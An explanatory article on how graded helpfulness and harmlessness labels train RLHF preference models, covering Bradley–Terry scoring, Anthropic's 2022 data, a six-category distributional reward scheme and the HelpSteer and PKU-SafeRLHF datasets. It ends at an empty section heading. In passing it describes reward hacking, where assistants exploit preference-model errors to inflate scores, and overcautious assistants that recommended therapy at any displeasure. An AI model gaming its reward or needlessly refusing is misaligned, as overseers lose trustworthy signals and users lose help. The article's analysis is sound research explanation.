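# Graded labels for helpful and harmless AI responses, and how they shape preference models

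## How labelled responses become a preference model

A preference model, also called a reward model in many papers, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a numerical score for the response. It learns to score from annotators' labels. An annotator may mark one response as better than another, or may grade a single response as helpful, neutral or unhelpful, or as harmless or harmful. Developers then train an AI assistant to produce responses that earn high scores, so the annotators' judgements shape the assistant's behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

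*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and fit a preference model to it. Finally, they generate responses with the language model and train it to favour those that the preference model scores highly.

### One prompt, from question to reward

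Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous if mixed. The language model produces two responses. Response A names some common combinations to avoid, such as bleach and ammonia, and explains what to do after an accident. Response B declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response are stored as one record in the dataset.

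The preference model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training adjusts the model over many thousands of records so that it scores the chosen response in each above the rejected one. According to Lambert, developers mostly make only one pass over the data, because further passes tend to make the model learn quirks of that particular dataset.

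Then the assistant practises against the scores. It writes a response, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No annotator has to read anything at this stage, so it can run on far more prompts than people could label. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 137,000 prompts from the data they had collected and another 369,000 that a language model had written. Their reward was the preference model's score minus a small penalty:

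$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without such a term, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the preference model's errors.

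Bai and colleagues found evidence of these errors when they split their labels into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They then trained assistants against one preference model and scored them with both. The scores agreed at first but diverged after roughly 150,000 training samples, with the preference model used in training giving higher scores. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore an artefact of the half of the labels used in training.

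The annotator can be a language model instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the model reads a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and picks the response that better fits the principle. Anthropic reported in *Claude's Constitution*, an early post on the method, that its model had received no human data on harmlessness. The company has continued the practice. *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, now produces for its successors.

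Price is one reason to use AI labels. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. Human labels are still used, however. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased, and a consistent bias is harder to notice because it runs through the whole dataset. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI labels first and expects larger projects to add human ones eventually.

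### Helpful and harmless

A response is helpful to the extent that it serves what the user needs, and harmless to the extent that it avoids causing or assisting injury to the user or anyone else. These definitions are about as precise as the ordinary meanings of the words allow. Bai and colleagues did not try to define either term and let their annotators interpret both as they saw fit.

Anthropic has since described helpfulness and harm in more detail. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) counts a response as helpful if it meets the immediate request, the purpose behind it and the user's unstated standards, while respecting the user's right to decide and attending to the user's wellbeing. For harm, it lists factors to weigh, including how probable and severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, and whether the information is freely available anyway.

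The question about household chemicals, one of their examples, shows why helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The same list that keeps a family safe could help somebody make a poisonous gas. An annotator who grades only harmlessness might well rank the refusal first, while one who grades only helpfulness would rank it last. Askell and Carlsmith add that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, since withholding useful information has its own downsides.

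The conflict also appears in measurements. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, which means they systematically scored the wrong response higher. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data performed adequately on both, and larger models performed better.

### Ratings, comparisons and kinds of scale

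A rating labels a single response. Lambert gives a typical scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and a graded comparison also records by how much, for instance on five levels from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Ratings and graded comparisons may both appear in a spreadsheet as integers from 1 to 5, so they are easy to confuse.

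Most preference models learn from comparisons, which people find easier to make than ratings. Zhao remarks that an annotator may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. But a comparison doesn't show how good either response is, so the preferred one may still be bad. Pairing a high-rated response with a lower-rated one turns ratings into a comparison, but the ratings can't be recovered from the comparison alone.

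The scale of a set of labels determines which calculations make sense. Labels on a nominal scale, such as "violence" and "privacy" for types of harm, are only names and have no order. An ordinal scale ranks labels without fixing the distance between neighbouring levels. For example, helpful ranks above neutral and neutral above unhelpful, but by unknown amounts. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, so averages make sense.

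It is tempting to number ordinal labels and average them anyway. Suppose two annotators both grade response X as neutral, while response Y gets one "unhelpful" and one "helpful". The average then depends on the numbers somebody chose for the levels:

| Unhelpful, neutral, helpful | Average for X | Average for Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Y |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | X |

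All three numberings respect the order of the levels. The annotators' labels are the same in every row, and the winner changes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is a formula from 1952, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score and can be any number, turns this into

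$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, their strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The first response's chance of winning the comparison is its share of the total strength, $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

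Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the model scores two responses 2 and 1, it gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator will choose the first and 0.27 that the annotator will choose the second. The loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. A training step widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second, by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose the first response, the changes cancel because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the gap stays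 at 1.

So what a gap records is how consistently annotators choose one response over the other. That is different from how much better they think it is. If everybody finds response A a shade better than B, and everybody finds C vastly better than D, the two pairs yield identical labels, and nothing in the loss separates them. (In practice a pair often carries just one label, and the preference model has to pool evidence from pairs that resemble each other.)

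Bai and colleagues tested the accuracy of the predicted probabilities by comparing the gap between two responses' scores with how often annotators chose the higher-scoring one. Preference models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. When they predicted a 73% chance that annotators would choose a response, annotators chose it close to 73% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

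The formula contains only the difference $r_i - r_j$, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, or −4 and −5. Zhao proves the slightly stronger result that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no predicted preference, even if the constant differs between prompts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. Under this loss, a score of 3 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem doesn't show that the answer is better than the poem, or that either is any good.

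A preference model trained on comparisons alone has no built-in score above which a response is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore concludes that anyone who wants to block unsafe responses by their score also needs to calibrate the scores into probabilities.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied the common technique of generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score. When every candidate is poor, this technique returns the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. To fix this, they let annotators reject all the responses and set the score of rejection at zero, so a positive score means that an annotator would be more likely to accept the response than reject it. Their system could then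 return nothing when no response scored above a threshold, which cut the failures by 70%. Annotators had to supply this new information because the old comparisons didn't record whether any response was acceptable.

### The 2022 Anthropic data

Bai and colleagues' dataset is an early and influential case of annotators giving more information than the preference model received. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's language models and saw two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

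Asking annotators to choose the worse response kept moving conversations in a harmful direction, so the data held many examples of what an assistant should not do and few skilful answers to harmful requests. Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this on too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and advised others to have annotators choose the better response.

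The interface also let workers say how strongly they preferred their choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, with four points on each side and no option for a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. On an eight-point scale, this discards 4 and 5, merges 1, 2 and 3 into "A is better", and merges 6, 7 and 8 into "B is better". The loss therefore uses the same label whether a worker found a response moderately or overwhelmingly better.

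Filtering out weak preferences may reduce noise, since they are presumably the least reliable labels. Even on a sample of about 320 comparisons that had passed the filter, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Binary labels also spare developers from deciding how many "slightly betters" make one "much better". But a pair that a worker could barely separate is evidence that the two scores should be close together, and the filter removed that evidence. The good calibration results do not settle whether the filtering was worthwhile, because they came from held-out comparisons that had passed the same filter.

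Other researchers have since audited these labels, and several later training losses use the strength of preference, which Anthropic's team did not use. Anyone who designs a label scheme has to consider what information a preference model loses when levels are merged, and whether splitting them adds information or only disagreement among annotators.

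## A six-category scheme worked through, from definitions to rewards

A binary comparison doesn't show whether nearly everybody would have made that choice or only one unusual annotator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve this information in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*. Many annotators rate the same response, and a preference model called the Distributional Preference Reward Model learns to predict what share of annotators will give each rating.

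Each annotator gives a response two grades. The first is helpful, neutral helpful or not helpful, and the second is harmless or harmful, which makes six combinations. Each combination has a fixed reward, so we can trace the path from the wording of a label to the reward that trains the assistant.

### The five definitions

Li and colleagues define each grade in a sentence and give it a score of its own:

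| Grade | Definition, in short | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Deals with the question or task accurately and usefully | 1 |
| Neutral helpful | Gives the necessary information, perhaps without much value or insight | 0.5 |
| Not helpful | Lacks the information or help the user needed, or contains incorrect or irrelevant information | −1 |
| Harmless | Has no negative effects and causes no misinformation or confusion, whether or not it is useful | 0 |
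| Harmful | Contains incorrect or misleading information that could confuse, misinform or have other bad consequences | −3 |

The definitions of "not helpful" and "harmful" both include incorrect information, so one mistake can count twice. The paper reprints a dialogue in which a user wants to learn to play horseshoes and the assistant replies that a horseshoe is about 3 to 3.5 inches long, roughly half the length of the shoes used in the game. Taken literally, the definitions make this reply not helpful because it contains an error, and harmful because the error could confuse the user. The reply therefore falls into the worst of the six categories, even though the mistake might, at most, lead someone to buy the wrong horseshoes.

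Accurate answers have the opposite problem. Correct instructions for making a poisonous gas have negative effects, so they are not harmless. But they contain nothing incorrect or misleading, so they don't meet the definition of harmful either. In fact, a helpful response has to be accurate and a harmful one has to be incorrect or misleading, which leaves the category "helpful, harmful" almost empty on a strict reading. (An answer can be accurate and still mislead, so perhaps not completely empty.)

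Annotators presumably fall back on the ordinary meaning of "harmful", which makes sense of all six categories. In one prompt, Li and colleagues also ask annotators to judge harm without considering helpfulness. That should reduce the double counting, but the same sentence lists misinformation as a kind of harm. A clearer division would put accuracy under helpfulness and reserve harm for injury. A wrong dose in a medical answer would still lower both grades, as it should, because that error can hurt somebody, while an error about the length of a horseshoe would lower only the helpfulness grade.

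### The six rewards

The third column below gives the sum of the individual scores listed in the paper. The fourth gives the same sum with "harmful" scored −2 instead of −3.

| Category | Reward in the paper | Sum with harmful = −3 | Sum with harmful = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Helpful, harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Not helpful, harmless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
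| 4. Helpful, harmful | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5. Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 6. Not helpful, harmful | −3 | −4 | −3 |

So the rewards are additive only if the penalty for harm is 2. The −3 in the list of single scores may be a slip, since it is also the reward of the worst category. It doesn't affect training because the loss and the assistant's reward both use the six combined values, but anyone who rebuilt the scheme from the single scores would penalize harm much more heavily.

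Li and colleagues don't derive these values from anything. They are choices, and some of them are stronger than they look. "Neutral helpful" sits 0.5 below "helpful" and 1.5 above "not helpful", so the label called neutral is really a modest success. Harm costs 2 however good the response is otherwise, and so does falling from helpful to not helpful. Being useless is therefore exactly as bad as being harmful. (Adding is only one way to join two grades, and other rules avoid this equivalence.)

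### From annotators' choices to one reward

Each annotator's choice becomes a row of six numbers, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. Averaging the rows over all annotators gives the share who chose each category, and this distribution is the training target for the response. If nine out of ten annotators choose "helpful, harmless" and the tenth chooses "neutral helpful, harmless", the target is [0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0].

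To train an assistant, the six predicted shares have to become a single reward. Li and colleagues multiply each predicted share $\mu_i$ by the reward $r_i$ of its category and add up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \mu_i\, r_i$$

For the distribution above this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

When a new annotator joins after $N$ people have voted, the new share of each category is the old share times $N$, plus 1 if the newcomer chose that category or 0 if not, all divided by $N + 1$. If an eleventh annotator finds the response helpful but harmful, the share for the first category falls from 0.9 to 9/11, and the expected reward falls from 0.95 to 8.5/11, or about 0.77. Li and colleagues call this a Bayesian updater, though it computes a running average. They also mean it to handle opinions that change over time, but it adapts rather slowly because it adds a person's new vote without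 removing the old one.

Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these rewards mean the same thing for every prompt. An expected reward of 0.95 is always close to the best grade, so a developer could reasonably set a minimum acceptable value.

However, quite different responses can have the same value. Suppose a user asks how to get past the lock on a neighbour's front door. One response only declines, and every annotator grades it "not helpful, harmless", which earns −1. Another gives clear, correct instructions, and every annotator grades it "helpful, harmful", which also earns −1. A third might split the annotators, with half choosing the best category and half the worst, so its expected reward is (1 − 3)/2 = −1.

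Because the refusal and the instructions earn equal rewards, the rewards do not shift their relative odds during reinforcement learning, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps those odds where they were. If the model was more likely to explain the lock than to refuse before training, it still will be afterwards.

Unanimity is also rare. Say everybody agrees that the instructions are helpful and a share $h$ of annotators also considers them harmful. The expected reward is then

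$$1 \cdot (1-h) - 1 \cdot h = 1 - 2h$$

This is above −1 for any $h$ below 1. If 99 of 100 annotators call the instructions harmful, the reward is −0.98, which still beats the refusal. A bare refusal can never win against an answer everybody finds helpful, however many people object to it. If harm counted for −3 instead of −2, as in the list of single scores, the reward would be $1 - 3h$, and the refusal would win once more than two-thirds of annotators objected.

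If the instructions are mediocre and every annotator grades them neutral helpful, the refusal scores higher when more than 75% of annotators see harm. Under these rewards, the better a harmful answer is, the less likely a refusal is to outscore it.

The comparison then depends heavily on how annotators grade a thoughtful refusal. If it gives a reason and suggests calling a locksmith, they might grade it neutral helpful, one step higher on the helpfulness scale, which would raise its reward from −1 to 0.5. The refusal would then score higher than the good instructions if more than 25% of annotators found the instructions harmful, down from a break-even point of 100%.

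### Cross-entropy and optimal transport

Because this preference model outputs six probabilities instead of one score, training needs a loss that compares them with the annotators' actual shares. The standard choice for predicting categories is cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} \mu_i^{t} \log \mu_i^{s}$$

where $\mu^t$ is the target distribution and $\mu^s$ the predicted one.

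Li and colleagues object that cross-entropy ignores which wrong category the model predicts. In their example, the target is [0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. One prediction moves the 0.1 to the third category, meaning that a tenth of people find the response harmless but not helpful. Another moves it to the sixth, meaning that a tenth find it useless and harmful. The second prediction is clearly further from the target, but cross-entropy is the same for both.

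Both predictions in the example give the second category a probability of zero although 10% of annotators chose it, so both losses are infinite. The point still holds if the model leaves 0.01 in the second category and moves the other 0.09, because cross-entropy is then about 0.56 for both predictions.

Optimal transport brings in distance. Think of each distribution as sand in six buckets. The loss is the cost of the cheapest way to turn the predicted arrangement into the target, where moving sand costs its amount times the distance it travels:

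$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = |r_i - r_j|$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from category $i$ of the prediction to category $j$ of the target, and $M_{ij}$ is the difference between the two categories' rewards. The second category has a reward of 0.5 and the third a reward of −1, so moving 0.1 between them adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the total. Moving 0.1 between the second category and the sixth, which has a reward of −3, adds 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

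The idea comes from *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015), in which Frogner, Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of loss to supervised learning. A Wasserstein distance is an optimal transport cost based on a proper measure of distance. The paper's motivating example was the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, two breeds that are nearly impossible to tell apart in photographs. Confusing them is a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a cat, and a loss can penalize it less. In a toy version of the problem, the researchers placed categories on a plane and randomly switched some training labels to nearby ones. At every level of noise, models trained with the Wasserstein loss made predictions closer to the truth than models trained with the standard logistic loss.

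That precedent is encouraging, since confusion is likely between neighbouring categories such as "helpful" and "neutral helpful". But the method's quality depends on the distances between labels. Frogner and colleagues assume these distances form a metric, which means that two different labels are always a positive distance apart. The six categories break this rule because "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so the distance between them is zero.

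A preference model could therefore have a loss of 0 even if it predicted that everyone would find a plain refusal helpful and harmful, when everyone actually finds it unhelpful and harmless. These two categories are arguably the pair that a safety team would most want to keep separate.

The formula for transport along a line shows the same thing. Since every distance is a difference between rewards, the categories lie on a line from −3 to 1. Sorting them by reward gives

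$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left|F_k^{s} - F_k^{t}\right| \left(r_{(k+1)} - r_{(k)}\right)$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest reward and $F_k$ is the total share in the $k$ lowest categories, predicted or actual. Between the two categories at −1 the bracket is zero and the term drops out, so nothing in the loss pins down how their combined share divides.

This doesn't affect the assistant's reward, because both categories contribute −1. It does affect any use of the separate shares, such as flagging responses that many people would consider harmful. A better cost would add the difference in helpfulness to the difference in harm. With "harmful" worth −2, the two categories would be 2 + 2 = 4 apart, the same distance as between the best and worst categories.

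The same zero also affects the data preparation. To avoid overconfident targets, Li and colleagues take each response on which the annotators are unanimous and move 0.001 of the probability to the next most likely category, turning [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] into [0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0]. This distorts the target less than the usual practice of spreading that probability over every category. For a unanimous "helpful, harmless", spreading it evenly requires more than four times as much transport. However, their proof treats the next most likely category as the nearest one, and for a unanimous "not helpful, harmless" the nearest category is "helpful, harmful". The effect is negligible at 0.001, but "helpful, harmful" is an odd alternative label for a refusal.

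Li and colleagues also prove that a higher expected reward always means a shorter distance to the ideal, a response that everybody finds helpful and harmless. A simpler argument than theirs is that every share of the distribution has to move from its own reward up to 1, so the distance is 1 minus the expected reward. The distribution with an expected reward of 0.95 is 0.05 away. The theorem would hold for any six rewards that rank the ideal category highest, so it is no evidence for these particular six.

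A further claim, that whichever of two responses more people favour will have the higher reward, is false in the everyday sense of "favour". Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators find response X helpful and harmless, and the other 20 find it not helpful and harmful. X's reward is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If all 100 find response Y neutral helpful and harmless, its reward is 0.5. Y therefore has the higher reward, even though 80 annotators graded X above Y. The proof works because it takes "more widely accepted" to mean closer to the ideal in transport cost, which is equivalent to having a higher expected reward.

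A developer might want Y to win, since that result heeds a seriously worried minority. But the result depends on scoring the worst category at −3. If that score were above −1.5, X would win.

Cross-entropy can also preserve disagreement when each response has only one annotator, an advantage the paper doesn't mention. If 60% of many similar responses receive the best label and 40% the worst, the best prediction under cross-entropy is that same split. Under optimal transport, moving probability p from the best category to the worst raises the loss by 4p for the 60% and lowers it by 4p for the 40%, so the best prediction is 100% for the best category. The transport loss needs several annotators per response, so that each target is already a distribution, to keep the disagreement that the scheme was meant to preserve.

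### The experiment

Li and colleagues took 12,000 pairs of responses from the Anthropic comparisons of 2022, 8,000 from the helpfulness data and 4,000 from the harmlessness data. They had no crowd of human annotators, so they asked a commercial language model (they give Claude and GPT-4 as examples) to act as the annotators for each of the 24,000 responses.

The language model first had to represent a wide range of people and divide 100% among the six categories. It then took on seven characters, whose choices updated the distribution. They included a strict 60-year-old scientist, a friendly kindergarten teacher, an impulsive teenager and a plain "helpful assistant".

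In the first step, when the language model rated the rejected response of a pair, its prompt included the distribution it had given the chosen one. The prompt also included a statement that people considered the rejected response less helpful, or less harmless, and that it should be expected to be worse. The new labels therefore largely reproduce the old comparisons. They add the language model's estimate of how far apart people would judge the two responses to be.

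The horseshoe dialogue gives some idea of how good such guesses are. Li and colleagues use it to show that different characters disagree. A language model playing a strict scientist preferred the reply with the 3-inch horseshoe because it was precise. When playing a machine-learning engineer, it preferred the other reply, which describes horseshoes as discs. Neither character pointed out that its preferred reply was wrong. Real annotators also disagree for other reasons, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated labels carry the language model's biases.

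(Anyone who wants to reproduce the data should watch the order of the categories. The prompt lists "helpful, harmful" second and "neutral helpful, harmless" third, while the reward table has them fourth and second. The prompt's own example, [0.8, 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0], has an expected reward of 0.9 in the prompt's order and 0.6 in the table's.)

The preference model was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. Li and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over the data, instead of the usual one, and kept the version that did best in evaluation. They used it to train three assistants: OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, OPT with 6.7 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. All are small and now several generations old.

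Each assistant came in five variants. One had no reinforcement learning, and one learned from an ordinary Bradley–Terry preference model. The other three learned from versions of the six-category model trained with cross-entropy, what the paper calls a Wasserstein loss, or optimal transport. It is unclear how the last two differ, because the paper describes a Wasserstein distance as a special case of optimal transport. The cost it specifies for the optimal transport variant, the absolute difference between rewards, falls under that special case.

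For the first set of results, Li and colleagues had the assistants answer new prompts and used the trained six-category model to predict how people would rate the answers. The optimal transport variant had the highest predicted share of favourable ratings and a much lower predicted share of "not helpful, harmful" ratings than the assistants it was compared with. All three six-category variants did better than the Bradley–Terry one.

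This is weak evidence, because the assistants were trained to raise their scores from the same preference model that then evaluated them. Anthropic's split-data experiment had already shown that such scores overstate the improvement. The presentation of these results also treats a larger share of "not helpful, harmless" responses as an improvement and a larger share of "helpful, harmful" responses as a decline. That is sensible, but the reward table values the two categories equally, and the transport loss does not train the model to separate them.

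For the second set, the commercial language model judged the responses, again playing the seven characters. It was given all five variants' answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and picked the best, so a variant no better than the others would win 20% of the time. The optimal transport variant won between 23% and 33% of the time, depending on the assistant and the character, and came first in all but one of the 21 combinations. This test is also somewhat circular, because the same model, playing the same characters, had produced the training labels.

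The most independent test used human judges. It covered only the Llama 2 assistant, with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that had played no part in training. These are the percentages of wins, next to those from the language model in its "general" role on prompts from the same dataset:

| Variant | Human judges | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 13.6 |
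| Bradley–Terry | 17.0 | 23.2 |
| Six categories, cross-entropy | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Six categories, Wasserstein | 21.9 | 15.2 |
| Six categories, optimal transport | 29.7 | 27.8 |

People chose the optimal transport variant well above the 20% mark, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method works. It is much less clear that the six categories caused this result. With cross-entropy, the same labels beat Bradley–Terry by 0.8 points among the human judges. That is too small to count as a difference, because the standard error of a 17% share would be about 1.2 points even with 1,000 judgements. The labels alone did even worse with the larger OPT assistant, where six of the seven simulated characters preferred the Bradley–Terry variant to the cross-entropy one. All seven preferred Bradley–Terry to the Wasserstein variant.

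Any gain therefore came mostly from the loss, or from whatever separates the optimal transport variant from the Wasserstein one. The gap between those two variants is nearly 8 points among the human judges, about as large as any between neighbouring rows, and the description of the two losses doesn't explain it.

The experiment also doesn't show that six is a good number of categories. Li and colleagues state that their method is agnostic to the granularity of the labels, and the formulas do work for any number of them. They also expect that more labels would make the distributions more precise, but they didn't compare six categories with four or ten. The Bradley–Terry variant can't serve as the comparison, because it differs in the kind of label and the loss as well as the number of levels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later studied granularity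 directly, though for graded comparisons rather than ratings. A first test of the six categories would need no new annotation. Adding the "neutral helpful" shares to the "helpful" ones turns every distribution into one over four categories, and the same preference model could train on those.

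## Choosing the levels: how many, how defined, and where refusals fall

Designers of a label scheme must decide what annotators grade, how many levels to offer, what each level means and what annotators can do when no level fits. Two public datasets differ greatly in these choices. HelpSteer, from Nvidia, grades helpfulness in detail and leaves harm out. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, grades harm in more detail than helpfulness.

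### One grade or several

In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and, separately, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They worried that a single grade doesn't show why a response received it. If annotators tend to prefer long responses, a preference model can learn to reward length, and nobody can tell from the labels alone.

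Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, coherence 0.63, and verbosity and complexity about 0.25 each. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of its correlation), and all four attributes together account for 73.0%, so the other three add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness.

They did seem to help in training. Wang and colleagues trained an assistant to write responses that match requested ratings, so that a user could ask for, say, high correctness and low verbosity. It scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with GPT-4 as the grader. Leaving out any one of the five ratings lowered the score. Leaving out correctness lowered it most, to 6.92, while leaving out helpfulness itself lowered it to 7.17. (The test is small, so the order of the ratings matters less than the fact that every removal hurt.)

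Complexity and verbosity differ from the other ratings because neither end of their scales is always better. A 4 for complexity means that an expert could have written the response, which wouldn't help a child who asked what gravity is. A developer who added up all five ratings to make a reward would therefore reward the assistant for complex language and long answers.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) more directly compares one grade with two. For one set of comparisons, annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together and chose one response from each pair. For the other, they made a separate choice for each quality. The researchers trained three assistants on each set and compared every assistant with its starting point. Separate choices gave the higher win rate on both qualities for all three. For the newest assistant, the win rate on harmlessness was 92.5% with separate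 choices and 86.8% with single ones.

The labels may not explain all of the improvement. The assistants trained on separate choices were also trained with a different algorithm, which treats harm as a constraint, and the experiment has no condition that varies only the labels.

### What each level means

HelpSteer's annotators worked from written definitions of every level. These are the ones for helpfulness and correctness, in short:

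| Rating | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely misses what the user wanted | Completely wrong or irrelevant, or no attempt at the task |
| 1 | Mostly misses it, but is usable in a small way | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 2 | Partially helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | A mix of correct and incorrect, perhaps with minor invented facts |
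| 3 | Mostly helpful, with some room for improvement | Mostly accurate, with a little missing and nothing misleading |
| 4 | Extremely helpful and completely in the spirit of the request | Accurate and complete |

An annotator can check the boundary between 2 and 3 for correctness, because a response either contains something false or misleading or it doesn't. But the difference between "mostly" and "extremely" helpful is a matter of degree, and two careful people could easily draw the line in different places.

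The wording also determines how much each kind of error lowers the score. A complete answer with one small invented fact can't get a 3 or a 4 for correctness, so it gets a 2. An answer that only leaves out a small detail gets a 3. An invention therefore lowers the score by two levels and an omission by one. That may well be the right ratio, but a designer should choose it deliberately.

Wang and colleagues added examples to the definitions. In one, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response just copies the passage's opening sentence. The example is labeled 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, which shows that a perfectly clear response can be useless. Annotators also took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses.

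### Kinds of harm and severity of harm

A designer can have annotators label harm by kind, by severity or by both. Labels for kind, such as "privacy violation", help developers find out what is going wrong and filter for it. But these labels are nominal, so a preference model can't learn from them which of two responses is worse, as it can from severity labels.

PKU-SafeRLHF has both. Its 265,000 prompt–response pairs carry a safe or unsafe label, and the unsafe ones also carry one or more of 19 categories, including violence, drugs, economic crime, cybercrime and animal abuse. Each unsafe pair then has one of three severity levels:

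| Severity | Impact | What dealing with it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or a limited effect on society, with no law broken | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; possibly illegal, but usually without severe long-term consequences | Government or professional agencies |
| Severe | Groups are the target; possibly large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage | National or international resources |

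The moderate level is very wide, ranging from a business using unlicensed music to the killing of one person. Unsurprisingly, 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are moderate, while 13.5% are minor and 14% are severe. The chance that two random unsafe pairs share a level is 0.135² + 0.725² + 0.14², or about 56%. Ji and colleagues tell annotators that one of two responses at the same level can still be safer, and have them choose it, so the comparisons capture some differences in safety that the levels miss.

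The definitions and the examples don't always agree. In one example from the guidelines, a user wants to punish a schoolmate by force, and the response suggests luring him into an alley and beating him with an iron rod. The guidelines class this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. But the table defines minor harm as slight discomfort with no law broken. Annotators who follow the definition will label the same response differently from those who follow the example, and more training can't fix that.

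Labeling kinds of harm is difficult because some overlap and others don't fit the severity scale. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and an answer about how to bribe an official received both. The guidelines list no severe example of copyright infringement and no minor example of human trafficking.

Ji and colleagues trained a guard model on these labels. It distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, which fell to 85% when it also had to identify the severity level. It found 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and only 47% of the minor ones. The minor cases may be hard because there are few of them in the training data or because their boundary is unclear, but we can't tell which from these figures.

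### Where a refusal falls

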